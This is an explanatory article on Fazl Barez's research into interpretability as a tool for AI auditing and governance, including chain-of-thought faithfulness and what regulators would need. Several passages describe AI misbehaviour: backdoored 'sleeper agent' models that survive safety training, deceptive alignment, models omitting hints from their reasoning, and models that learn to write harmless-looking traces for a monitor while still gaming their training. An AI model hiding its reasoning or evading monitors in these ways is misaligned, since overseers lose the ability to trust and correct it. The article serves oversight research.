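# Fazl Barez on interpretability as a tool for AI policy and governance

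## Fazl Barez and the case for looking inside AI models

Fazl Barez is an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford. He studies what happens inside AI models as they produce an answer, and how regulators, auditors and other overseers could use that knowledge. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers don't set the weights by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough, and nobody needs to know what any particular weight is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

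Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to find the step-by-step computations that produce a behaviour. Much of this work has been for other machine learning researchers. Barez wants it to serve people outside the laboratory as well, and two of their tasks, auditing and verification, come up throughout his writing. In an audit, someone other than the team that built a model examines it to check stated claims about it. Verification means establishing that a specific claim about a model is true, including the claim that it lacks a dangerous mechanism.

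### Posts, funding and the tie to Martian

Barez's main post is in engineering at the University of Oxford. He is a Senior Researcher and leads the Technical Safety and Governance (TSG) Lab in Information Engineering, according to his university profile page, *Fazl Barez*, and a university news item of 13 November 2026. The TSG Lab site lists two principal investigators, Barez and Robert Trager. Trager also co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the university's Oxford Martin School. Barez runs technical work at the Initiative, and its staff list gives his title as "Technical AI Governance Lead", while the speaker page *Dr. Fazl Barez* of the Connected Life Summit, an Oxford conference, gives it as "Technical Director".

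Earlier he was a research consultant at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a technology and security policy fellow at the RAND Corporation, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez* page. Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the chipmaker NVIDIA support his research, so some of his funding comes from companies whose models an independent auditor would examine. This is common in the field and does not make the arguments wrong, but it is relevant when weighing proposals about audits.

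Barez has a commercial tie to Martian, an interpretability company. Martian appointed him Principal Scientist (Advisory), alongside his Oxford role, according to Plushcap's summary of the company's *Hiring Announcement*. He leads Martian's $1 million interpretability prize, and the 2026 survey lists the company among his affiliations. Martian also issued one of the main texts on interpretability as a policy tool, a December 2025 statement about what the prize should reward. The company stands to gain if regulators start to ask for the understanding of models that it sells, although it says bluntly in the same statement that few engineers rely on such tools.

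### What testing from outside can and cannot settle

Behavioural testing means judging a model only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. Most evaluation works this way. Testers give a model a set of questions and count the right answers, or they try to provoke harmful replies and record how often they succeed. The method costs little and requires only the ability to send the model questions. A single dangerous answer is enough to prove that the model can give it. An overseer who wants to know how often a medical model is wrong should test it on many patients, and studying its internals would not replace that.

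Test scores may not reveal how a model handles inputs that nobody tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Barez co-wrote, points out that two models can get identical scores while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut. A hospital could not tell from the scores that the shortcut fails on its own patients. If a model can tell when someone is testing it, behaving well in the test is also weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Barez lists this kind of situational awareness among his research interests.

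Internal access is the permission and the means to read, and sometimes change, a model's weights and activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same between inputs, activations are computed anew each time, so a record of them describes one particular computation.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which restricts them to models whose weights are available. Companies often keep the weights of their most powerful models private, and these models cause the most concern about safety. An outside auditor can look inside them only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

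### A worked example: the recommendation against surgery

Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, uses a hypothetical medical case to show the value of each kind of evidence. A general practitioner asks a model whether a 72-year-old patient should have surgery, and the model recommends against it. The doctor thinks the patient is fit enough and wants to know the reason. The model may have counted the patient's age directly against surgery, or it may have formed an internal estimate of general risk from age and everything else in the record. Weighing risk is ordinary medicine, but marking a patient down for age alone may be a bias that needs correcting.

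The doctor can learn something without access to the model's internals. If the doctor resubmits the same record with the age changed to 45 and the model now recommends surgery, that is causal evidence that age affected the answer. But this result fits both explanations, because a lower age would also lower an estimate of general risk. Further variations would narrow the possibilities, though only for the records the doctor thinks to try.

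The doctor could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. This might mention a heart condition but leave out age. Whether the doctor can trust it depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. In 2025 Barez and co-authors argued that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation.

A researcher with internal access could run the patient's record through the model and notice that one neuron, a single unit of the network, becomes strongly active at the words "patient age 72". The neuron might detect age, but Barez lists other readings that fit the observation equally well. It could respond to risk factors, to numbers above 50, or to the idea of an elderly patient. The researcher can separate these readings by choosing patients for whom they predict different things. Barez proposes a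 young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few, and also considers a neuron that responds only when old age and high risk occur together.

| Patient | Age detector | Risk detector | Detector of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, few risk factors | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| Young, many risk factors | quiet | active | quiet |
| Elderly, few risk factors | active | quiet | quiet |
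| Elderly, many risk factors | active | active | active |

A researcher can tell the three detectors apart only by looking at the two middle rows. With ordinary hospital records, it is easy to look only at the top and bottom rows, because older patients tend to have more risk factors.

Single neurons are often poor units of study because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, some of which people can label. It converts a list of activations into a longer list of values. Training pushes it to keep most of those values at or near zero for any given input while still rebuilding the original activations as closely as possible. The few values that remain active are the features, and ideally one of them tracks age and another tracks risk. The labels need the same testing as the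 neuron did. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-style text, but it failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. For the surgery model, a researcher would collect activations from thousands of records, label each patient as over or under 65, train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that information about age is present at that point in the network. That would be unsurprising, since the record states the patient's age, and a second probe might read general risk from the same activations just as accurately. Neither result would show whether the model used the information to reach its recommendation. Barez and colleagues make the general point that researchers must consider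 carefully what follows from the mere presence of information in a network.

An intervention changes something inside a model, such as an activation or a weight, to see or alter its effect on the output. In the simplest kind, called ablation, the researcher sets the suspect neuron to zero and runs the model on the same record again. Another kind replaces the neuron's value with the one it took for a 45-year-old patient. Since the record and the rest of the model start out the same, any change in the recommendation must come from the change to that neuron. If the model now recommends surgery, the neuron was part of the cause. If the recommendation stays the same, the neuron did not drive it by itself, however closely it tracks age, although other parts of the network may have carried the same information and made up for the loss.

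Of the three internal methods, only the intervention tests what causes a recommendation, because activations and probes just show what accompanies it.

It does not reveal what the neuron means, so the researcher has to combine methods to answer the doctor's question. Suppose the researcher has used the contrasting patients to find one component that tracks age and another that tracks general risk. The researcher then sets the age component to the value for a younger patient and keeps the risk component fixed. If the recommendation still flips, age was affecting it by a route other than the risk estimate. If it flips only when the risk component changes too, age was affecting it through risk, and the doctor has much less reason to suspect a plain age bias.

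Barez warns that removing a supposed age neuron that really tracks risk will also remove legitimate risk assessment. According to Lee and colleagues, many interventions affect several behaviours at once or fail to produce the same shift on similar inputs. Forcing an activation to a value it would never take in normal use may also produce an effect that has little to do with how the model ordinarily works. One flipped recommendation is therefore weak evidence, and a researcher would want to see the same result across many patients.

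Even a correct finding can be useless to the person who asked. In Barez's example, a doctor learns nothing useful from a report that neurons 4523 and 4891 in layer 15 are responsible. If the doctor instead learns that the model gave more weight to the patient's age than to strong vital signs, they can judge whether that was right and overrule it if necessary. The two findings differ in actionability, the degree to which an interpretability finding lets someone make a decision or a change they would not otherwise have made.

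### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In the surgery case, someone can see that an answer looks wrong. Overseers also have to worry about behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a 2024 experiment gave them a concrete reason to. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Barez, planted backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoors survived standard safety training, in which developers reinforce acceptable outputs and discourage harmful ones.

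This could happen because safety training corrects the outputs that come up during training, and without the trigger the bad output may never come up. A behavioural tester who does not know the trigger may never see the bad output either.

The researchers added the hidden behaviour deliberately, so the experiment is evidence about whether safety training removes such behaviour once it exists, not about how often models acquire it by themselves. Barez and colleagues cite the paper for a somewhat broader claim, that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training while pursuing others. The 2024 result makes that claim plausible but does not prove it.

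Later work found that backdoors can be removed. Orgad and colleagues describe latent adversarial training, a method Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2024, which disturbs a model's internal representations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. It removed backdoors without requiring knowledge of the trigger, because it was designed to defend against unforeseen vulnerabilities. This complicates the argument for interpretability a little. The method drew on earlier insights into how models represent concepts, and it requires internal access, but people can use it without explaining how a given backdoor works. Auditors still have the harder job of establishing that a particular model has no backdoor left. Orgad and colleagues leave open whether black-box, or behavioural, testing alone could ever do that, though they clearly doubt it.

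### Barez's position and the main texts

On the Future of Life Institute's *Fazl Barez* page, Barez says that strong performance on tests does not necessarily mean a system will behave safely in a new situation, so overseers need to understand the mechanisms that could make it fail. He calls a plausible explanation of those mechanisms "only a first step" and says researchers must also show that it identifies the real cause and holds beyond the examples they started from. He also wants oversight to include independent evaluation, with evidence that policymakers and the public can assess for themselves.

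He developed this view, mostly with others, over about a year and a half. The paper on chain of thought came out in 2025, followed that December by Martian's statement on interpretability and policy. On 8 January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published his sole-authored agenda for automated auditing and correction. The two position papers, on interpretability as evaluation and on actionability, date from May 2026. In a short *Expert Comment* piece for Oxford's news pages on 21 September, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Maike Osborne is a professor of machine learning and co-directs the Initiative. In November 2026 Barez and 26 co-authors published the long survey of mechanistic interpretability, built around the question of whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

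## Whether a model's written reasoning can serve as audit evidence

An auditor without internal access can often still read a model's chain of thought. It is easy to collect and resembles the written reasoning a doctor or an engineer might keep on file. In July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. The paper's 16 authors include Robert Trager and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper gathers other people's results, surveys how researchers describe chain of thought, and proposes ways of testing it, but it includes no new experiments on models.

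### What a trustworthy trace would have to do

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a model's written reasoning. It must be procedurally sound, meaning that it follows the standards of its field, such as logic or the law. It must be causally relevant, meaning that the answer depends on the stated steps. If replacing a statement with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the statement was irrelevant. The reasoning must also be complete, disclosing all the causes that mattered, though it does not need a line of text for every internal operation.

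In their example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It typically uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the wrong hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model writes the same steps but copies 32 into the last line and does not mention the hint.

This trace is unsound because the sides add up to 30, which anyone can check by hand. Testing causal relevance requires an experiment. If someone changes the third side in the trace to 14 cm and the model still answers 32, the work with Pythagoras's theorem played no part in the answer. If the model answers 30 when the hint is removed, the trace is incomplete, because it omits a hint that changed the answer.

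Copying would be harder to detect if the hint were correct. The trace would look flawless, and removing the hint would not change the answer, since the model can work out 30 without it. An auditor would have to replace the hint with a wrong number to discover the copying.

Barez and colleagues treat all three conditions as necessary, which makes soundness part of faithfulness. Suppose the surgery model wrote that it advised against the operation purely because the patient was 72, and that was its real reason. The trace would be just what an auditor needs, but it would not count as faithful under their definition because the reasoning is medically unsound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, separates whether a trace reflects what the model relied on from whether the reasoning is right, which is more useful for an audit.

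### How often researchers treat the trace as an explanation

Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each paper using the few passages that best matched the classification question. It identified 244 papers that built a system or dataset on chain of thought and presented chain of thought as a source of interpretability. Another 34 described chain of thought as interpretable without building on that claim.

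The prompt was leading because it began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable and that some papers claim otherwise. But Barez and colleagues sorted the latest 100 papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in 83% of cases. They reported 5% false positives, where GPT-4o flagged a claim and they did not, so GPT-4o probably did not inflate the total by much.

The figures for high-stakes fields are much weaker. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method), which treats each group as a random sample and ignores sorting errors.

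| Field | Papers making the claim | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 16 of 42 | 38% | 25% to 53% |
| Autonomous systems | 17 of 27 | 63% | 44% to 78% |
| Law | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |

Only the rate for autonomous systems is clearly above the overall 24%. Four papers are too few to support almost any conclusion about law. A researcher's claim that a system is interpretable also doesn't mean that any doctor or judge has relied on its reasoning traces.

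### Hints, shortcuts and silent corrections

The oldest evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are long out of date. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested them with prompts that reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern, but it never appeared in their written reasoning. When a bias pointed to a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for that option. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Barez and colleagues describe the figure this way in the body of their paper, but their introduction gives it as the share of answers that changed.

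Anthropic researchers ran a related test in 2025. They put an answer into the prompt as a hint, kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer, and checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, mentioned it about 25% of the time. Those from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from the same period, mentioned it about 39% of the time.

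Barez and colleagues also cite a more favourable figure for DeepSeek-R1, 59%, from James Chua and Owain Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). That was the model's best result, and its rate fell as low as zero depending on the kind of cue.

Other cases involve no hint. Iván Arcuschin, one of the 16 authors, had earlier documented with colleagues how models make a mistake in the trace and then continue as if they hadn't. For instance, a model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but later add the correct value, 13, to the other sides without comment, so someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

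Researchers at Anthropic also examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with something like a lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in school. The mismatch is hard to dispute because the researchers could compare the explanation with the computation. However, the model gave this explanation after answering, so the case concerns self-explanation more than reasoning written before an answer.

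Newer models do better on the hint test, though unevenly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, and model size predicted it poorly. Traces acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a false reminder of the model's own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

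These rates are less reliable than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge with broader criteria. Scores can vary widely with the choice of judge. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 68.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's traces acknowledged the hint, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models put the figure at 98.9%. An auditor should know who or what assigned a faithfulness score before accepting it.

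An auditor who sees only a model's final answer may also miss evidence that appears in its reasoning trace. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Why the text and the computation come apart

Barez and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the models work. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes information in many components at once, while a reasoning trace presents steps one at a time. A model asked for √144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run something like a root-finding procedure and match the question to similar ones from training. The trace will usually describe only one of these routes.

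This account plausibly explains why traces leave things out, but not how often the omissions matter. Much of the internal evidence also comes from small models. Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because the basic architecture is the same, but they leave open whether the barrier is fundamental.

### What an auditor should do with a trace

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers and developers not treat a chain of thought as sufficient without further verification, though they can keep using it to communicate. They also recommend testing its faithfulness rigorously where decisions depend on it, and developing methods that check the text against the causes of the model's answer.

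An auditor can therefore treat the trace as a set of claims to check. If the surgery model's trace cites a heart condition, the auditor can delete the condition from the record and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, that casts doubt on the stated reason.

Such checks depend on how much access a tester has to the model. A tester who cannot see the model's internals can delete or reword steps in the trace and let the model continue from there, though it may behave oddly if the edited text is unlike anything it would write. Barez and colleagues also suggest training a second model to distinguish traces that drove an answer from plausible fakes. A researcher with full internal access can alter the activations tied to a particular step. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a trace that passes these checks may still be unfaithful, because showing that the stated steps mattered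 does not rule out unstated ones.

In the 2026 agenda Barez describes the internal version in more detail. A researcher first identifies which components write the reasoning and which produce the answer, then disables or replaces some of the reasoning components. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change. The researcher also looks for a direct route from question to answer that bypasses the text, which would let the model reach an answer first and justify it later. Domain experts also check for traces that contain a serious error but end in a correct answer. Barez plans to test all this on models trained to write plausible reasoning while using shortcuts, but has not reported results.

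The test's results are harder to interpret than Barez suggests. He writes that an unchanged answer means the chain of thought "is not causally involved", but as with the age neuron, other parts of the network may make up for the loss. A changed answer may only mean that the researcher damaged the model.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided the second problem. They had small Qwen3 models follow chains of two to six invented facts and write down each step. They then replaced the activations at one written step with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. They knew what new answer the altered step should lead to, so they could count only the cases in which the model gave that answer, which damage alone would rarely produce.

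In the 4-billion-parameter model, 76.9% of the replacements produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activations in a random place. The model's answers therefore mostly depended on its written steps. In a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the rate was 54.8% at best, and it fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

Editing the text instead of the activations gave 88.2% for the larger model, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness. They may be partly right, but the internal method probably misses some real effects, because replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt succeeded in only 83% of cases when it should work nearly every time. The tasks were also artificial lookups, which are very different from a medical recommendation.

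### Is an unmentioned hint unfaithful or just left out?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), the most direct reply to the 2025 paper, appeared that December and was published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Zaman and Srivastava object to inferring that a trace is unfaithful because it omits the hint. They argue that any short text about a vast parallel computation must leave things out, so an omission may only mean that the account is incomplete.

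They began by reproducing the result they dispute. In three small models, when a hint led the model to its answer, the trace failed to mention the hint roughly 80% of the time or more. They then ran other tests on the same traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and the trace counted as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of traces passed in many settings, and about 60% passed in the best one. In another, they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, and the trace counted as faithful if unlearning any one step changed the answer. At least half the traces that this test could assess from Llama-3.2-3B passed.

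The results varied widely. None of 83 traces from Google's Gemma-3-4B on one dataset, with the hint attributed to a Stanford professor, counted as faithful on either test. Up to 72% of traces from the larger Qwen-3-32B passed the three-dots test. These tests measure causal relevance, meaning whether the text affected the answer, so a trace can pass them and still omit the factor an auditor cares about.

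Zaman and Srivastava next tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 traces per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* traces would mention it. If *n* traces switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, this probability is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor hint, the probability for Gemma reached nearly 90% at 16 traces, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra traces made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the options.

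The figure could reach 90% even if most traces omitted the hint. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 81% of the time, but someone who read a single trace would still miss it nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but they varied the number of traces, not their length. They answer the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that chance alone would make the curves rise for every kind of hint, which did not happen. Running the same input many times may still help auditors find factors that one trace omits.

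Their best evidence separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written trace. To measure the direct effect, they paired the hint with a trace written without it and measured how much the probability of the hinted answer rose. They then removed the hint from the question but kept the trace it had produced. With the professor hint, that trace still raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models, even though it never mentioned the hint, so the text influenced the answer rather than merely being added after the decision.

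This counts against the view that traces are mere afterthoughts, but it gives an auditor little reassurance. In one example, a trace reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads to the hinted answer. This argument helps produce the answer, but the trace doesn't disclose why the model made it.

The evidence is also limited by the model that judged whether traces mentioned a hint. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava saw the same overall pattern when they repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces without a single hint-related word.

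Much of the dispute is about whether faithfulness includes completeness. Barez and colleagues say it does, while Zaman and Srivastava treat the two as separate. Both groups want causal tests, and Zaman and Srivastava state that they do not claim every chain of thought is faithful. Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument where audits are concerned, because an undisclosed factor that changed the decision matters to an auditor whatever the omission is called. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that such an omission does not make the rest of the trace worthless.

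### Monitoring for misconduct

A monitor may need much less than a complete explanation. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation organisation METR gave models very hard mathematics problems along with clues to the answers. Some clues were simple enough for the model to use without writing anything down, while others needed written working. Among 21,272 runs with the harder clues, METR found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

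That standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. A trace can meet it by working through the clue's arithmetic, even if the model claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. METR considers the standard good enough for catching misconduct by a model. Given the traces without the clues, OpenAI's o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. But if one run in a thousand involved misconduct, a monitor with those rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

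Barez and colleagues accept part of this argument, acknowledging that on complex tasks the written steps may be part of the computation. They cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which traces revealed that models were gaming their training. The same work found that when developers rewarded traces that looked acceptable to a monitor, models learned to write harmless-looking ones while still misbehaving. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its traces. Bengio also co-wrote a 2025 paper that supports monitoring chains of thought and describes this monitoring in its title as a "new and fragile opportunity".

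The disagreement is over how much an auditor can infer when a trace does not mention something. If a model would need pages of working to plan an act of sabotage, a trace without such a plan is some evidence that the model did not make one. Age in the surgery case is more like METR's simple clues. A model can mark a patient down for being 72 without mentioning it, so a trace that omits age is very weak evidence that age had no effect.

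## What regulators and auditors would need from interpretability

A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer, so overseers also need usable evidence from inside the model. Barez described what that might involve in the December 2025 statement that he and Upadhyay wrote for Martian's $1 million prize. The statement calls for research and lists the faults that prize entries should address, along with the tools that institutions could use if researchers overcame those faults.

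### Four faults in current methods

Upadhyay and Barez call themselves optimists but set out the sceptic's case. They complain that many explanations don't generalise. For example, a neuron that seems to stand for one concept can turn out to respond to several. An auditor who relied on the original finding would know how the model behaves only on the inputs the researcher had tried.

They also say that the field has produced few tools that engineers use, and that its successes are narrow. For example, researchers worked out how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation covers that sentence template, but not how the model determines what pronouns refer to in ordinary text.

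The last problem is scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained sparse autoencoders with millions of features or more, but these still cover only part of one model's activations. Most methods also analyze a single pass through the network, while a reasoning model makes many passes and may use outside tools before it answers.

Incompleteness is probably the worst of these faults for a regulator, because a partial explanation can reveal a problem but cannot rule out others.

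### Tools that institutions could use

Upadhyay and Barez see the larger opportunity in giving regulators, company boards and safety teams new ways to oversee models. One idea is to build a simpler model that people can understand and that tracks a powerful model's safety-related behaviour. Someone would have to measure how often the two agree, especially on rare and dangerous inputs, and repeat the measurement after every update. Agreement on ordinary inputs would not be enough, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons. The simpler model is also likely to fail where the powerful one has abilities it lacks, and those may be the abilities that worry the regulator.

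Another idea, borrowed from arms control, is for a developer or state to show that its model lacks a certain dangerous mechanism without revealing proprietary details. Both sides would have to agree on a precise claim and a test they trust. The inspector would need to run the test without being able to copy the weights, and to confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use. Upadhyay and Barez don't specify a protocol, but invite researchers to propose one.

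In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk about auditing, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify.

According to the statement, results should also be readable by non-experts "without losing faithfulness". A summary for a regulator must leave out most of the technical detail but keep the uncertainties. "The model does not use age" and "we found no component that uses age in the 2,000 records we tried" are equally easy to read, but only the second helps the regulator judge how far to trust the result. A good test of such a summary would be to give officials cases with known answers and check whether they decide better with it.

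### Who would act on a finding

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies what someone should do, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that doing it helps. A claim about the surgery model such as "this could inform safer medical AI" would score low on both. "Reduce the activity of this component for patients over 65" is concrete, but unvalidated until someone shows that the model's advice improves and nothing else gets worse.

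Even researchers who try to make interpretability actionable often fall short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to say whom a finding is for, because different people need different things from it:

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
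|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data, remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points, ways to modify behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of errors |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning | Explanations in terms of their field |
| End users | Trust or override an answer | A plain, high-level reason |
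| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The last row groups policymakers with auditors, but their needs differ. A summary may be enough for a policymaker, but an auditor has to check whether the summary is true, and for that needs the underlying data, the code and a way to rerun the tests.

For policy, Orgad and colleagues would judge an interpretability method by whether it makes new forms of oversight feasible. It should support tools such as safety audits or licensing, be understandable to non-experts, and make monitoring and reducing risk cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. They take much of this from the Martian statement, which they cite, so the two texts don't independently support each other. The test is sensible, but it requires a cost comparison that they don't provide.

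### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets people seriously affected by certain decisions ask the organisation that used the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is narrower than Orgad and colleagues suggest when they cite the article for their claim that the Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems". A lender could probably give such an explanation for refusing a loan without anyone examining the model's activations.

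The Act's other duties for high-risk systems include risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release, as Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) note in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

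Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, suggests that interpretability could help evaluators detect a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, and help investigators identify which features of an input led to an incident. The survey treats verifying compliance with regulations or treaties as a more speculative use, whereas Upadhyay and Barez make it one of their main hopes. The survey's view seems more realistic, because an investigator can start from a known failure, while someone verifying compliance may have to rule out failures that nobody has seen.

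### How well current methods would hold up

A company that disagrees with an audit will challenge the evidence. Lee and colleagues set three standards that would help a finding withstand that challenge. It must be falsifiable, so a targeted test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across repeated runs and changes in the data. It must also be predictive, so people can use it to anticipate what the model will do in untested situations.

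Suppose an auditor reports that a component of the surgery model tracks age rather than general risk. The claim is falsifiable because a young, high-risk patient who activates the component would count against it. It is reproducible if another team finds the same thing with another hospital's records. It is predictive if the auditor can say in advance which patients will get bad advice.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

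| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must base its output on concepts that experts chose beforehand, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, so a doctor can correct a concept the model got wrong and get a new answer. Attention maps show how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input.

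None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the table omits interventions, although Lee and colleagues discuss their failings at length. The "yes" for probes looks generous. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that a probe can easily pick up a spurious correlation, and advises testing it on data that differs from its training data.

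A sound method may still be unnecessary if something simpler works as well. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, in which prompting and fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's output. The Martian statement cites a Google DeepMind result in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple probe at a safety-related classification task. DeepMind then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

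These results count against particular tools more than against looking inside models. A probe also reads activations, so the best-performing method in DeepMind's comparison was itself an interpretability method. Steering also matters mainly to developers. A better prompt might improve the surgery model's advice without revealing what had been wrong with it.

Upadhyay and Barez want interpretability methods to beat simple alternatives "with no exceptions". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says methods are worth developing if they come close to matching those alternatives. The more lenient standard suits auditors better, because a method with a lower average score may still catch faults that higher-scoring methods miss.

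### Access to the model

Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability methods require specialised software and detailed knowledge of how models work. Most also require access to a model's internals, which developers of the most powerful models rarely give outsiders.

Outside reviewers have often had to work with much less. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

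Access can improve quickly when a company agrees to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. A reviewer can learn a great deal from such documents and data, but they do not let the reviewer run an intervention on the model.

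A developer could keep its weights private and run an auditor's tests on its own computers. The auditor would then need some assurance that the developer had loaded the right model and returned the real results.

### Why absence is hard to verify

Full access would not solve the problem of verifying that a dangerous mechanism is absent, which Orgad and colleagues call "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models." One example proves that a mechanism exists, but proving that it doesn't requires a search that would have found it in any form.

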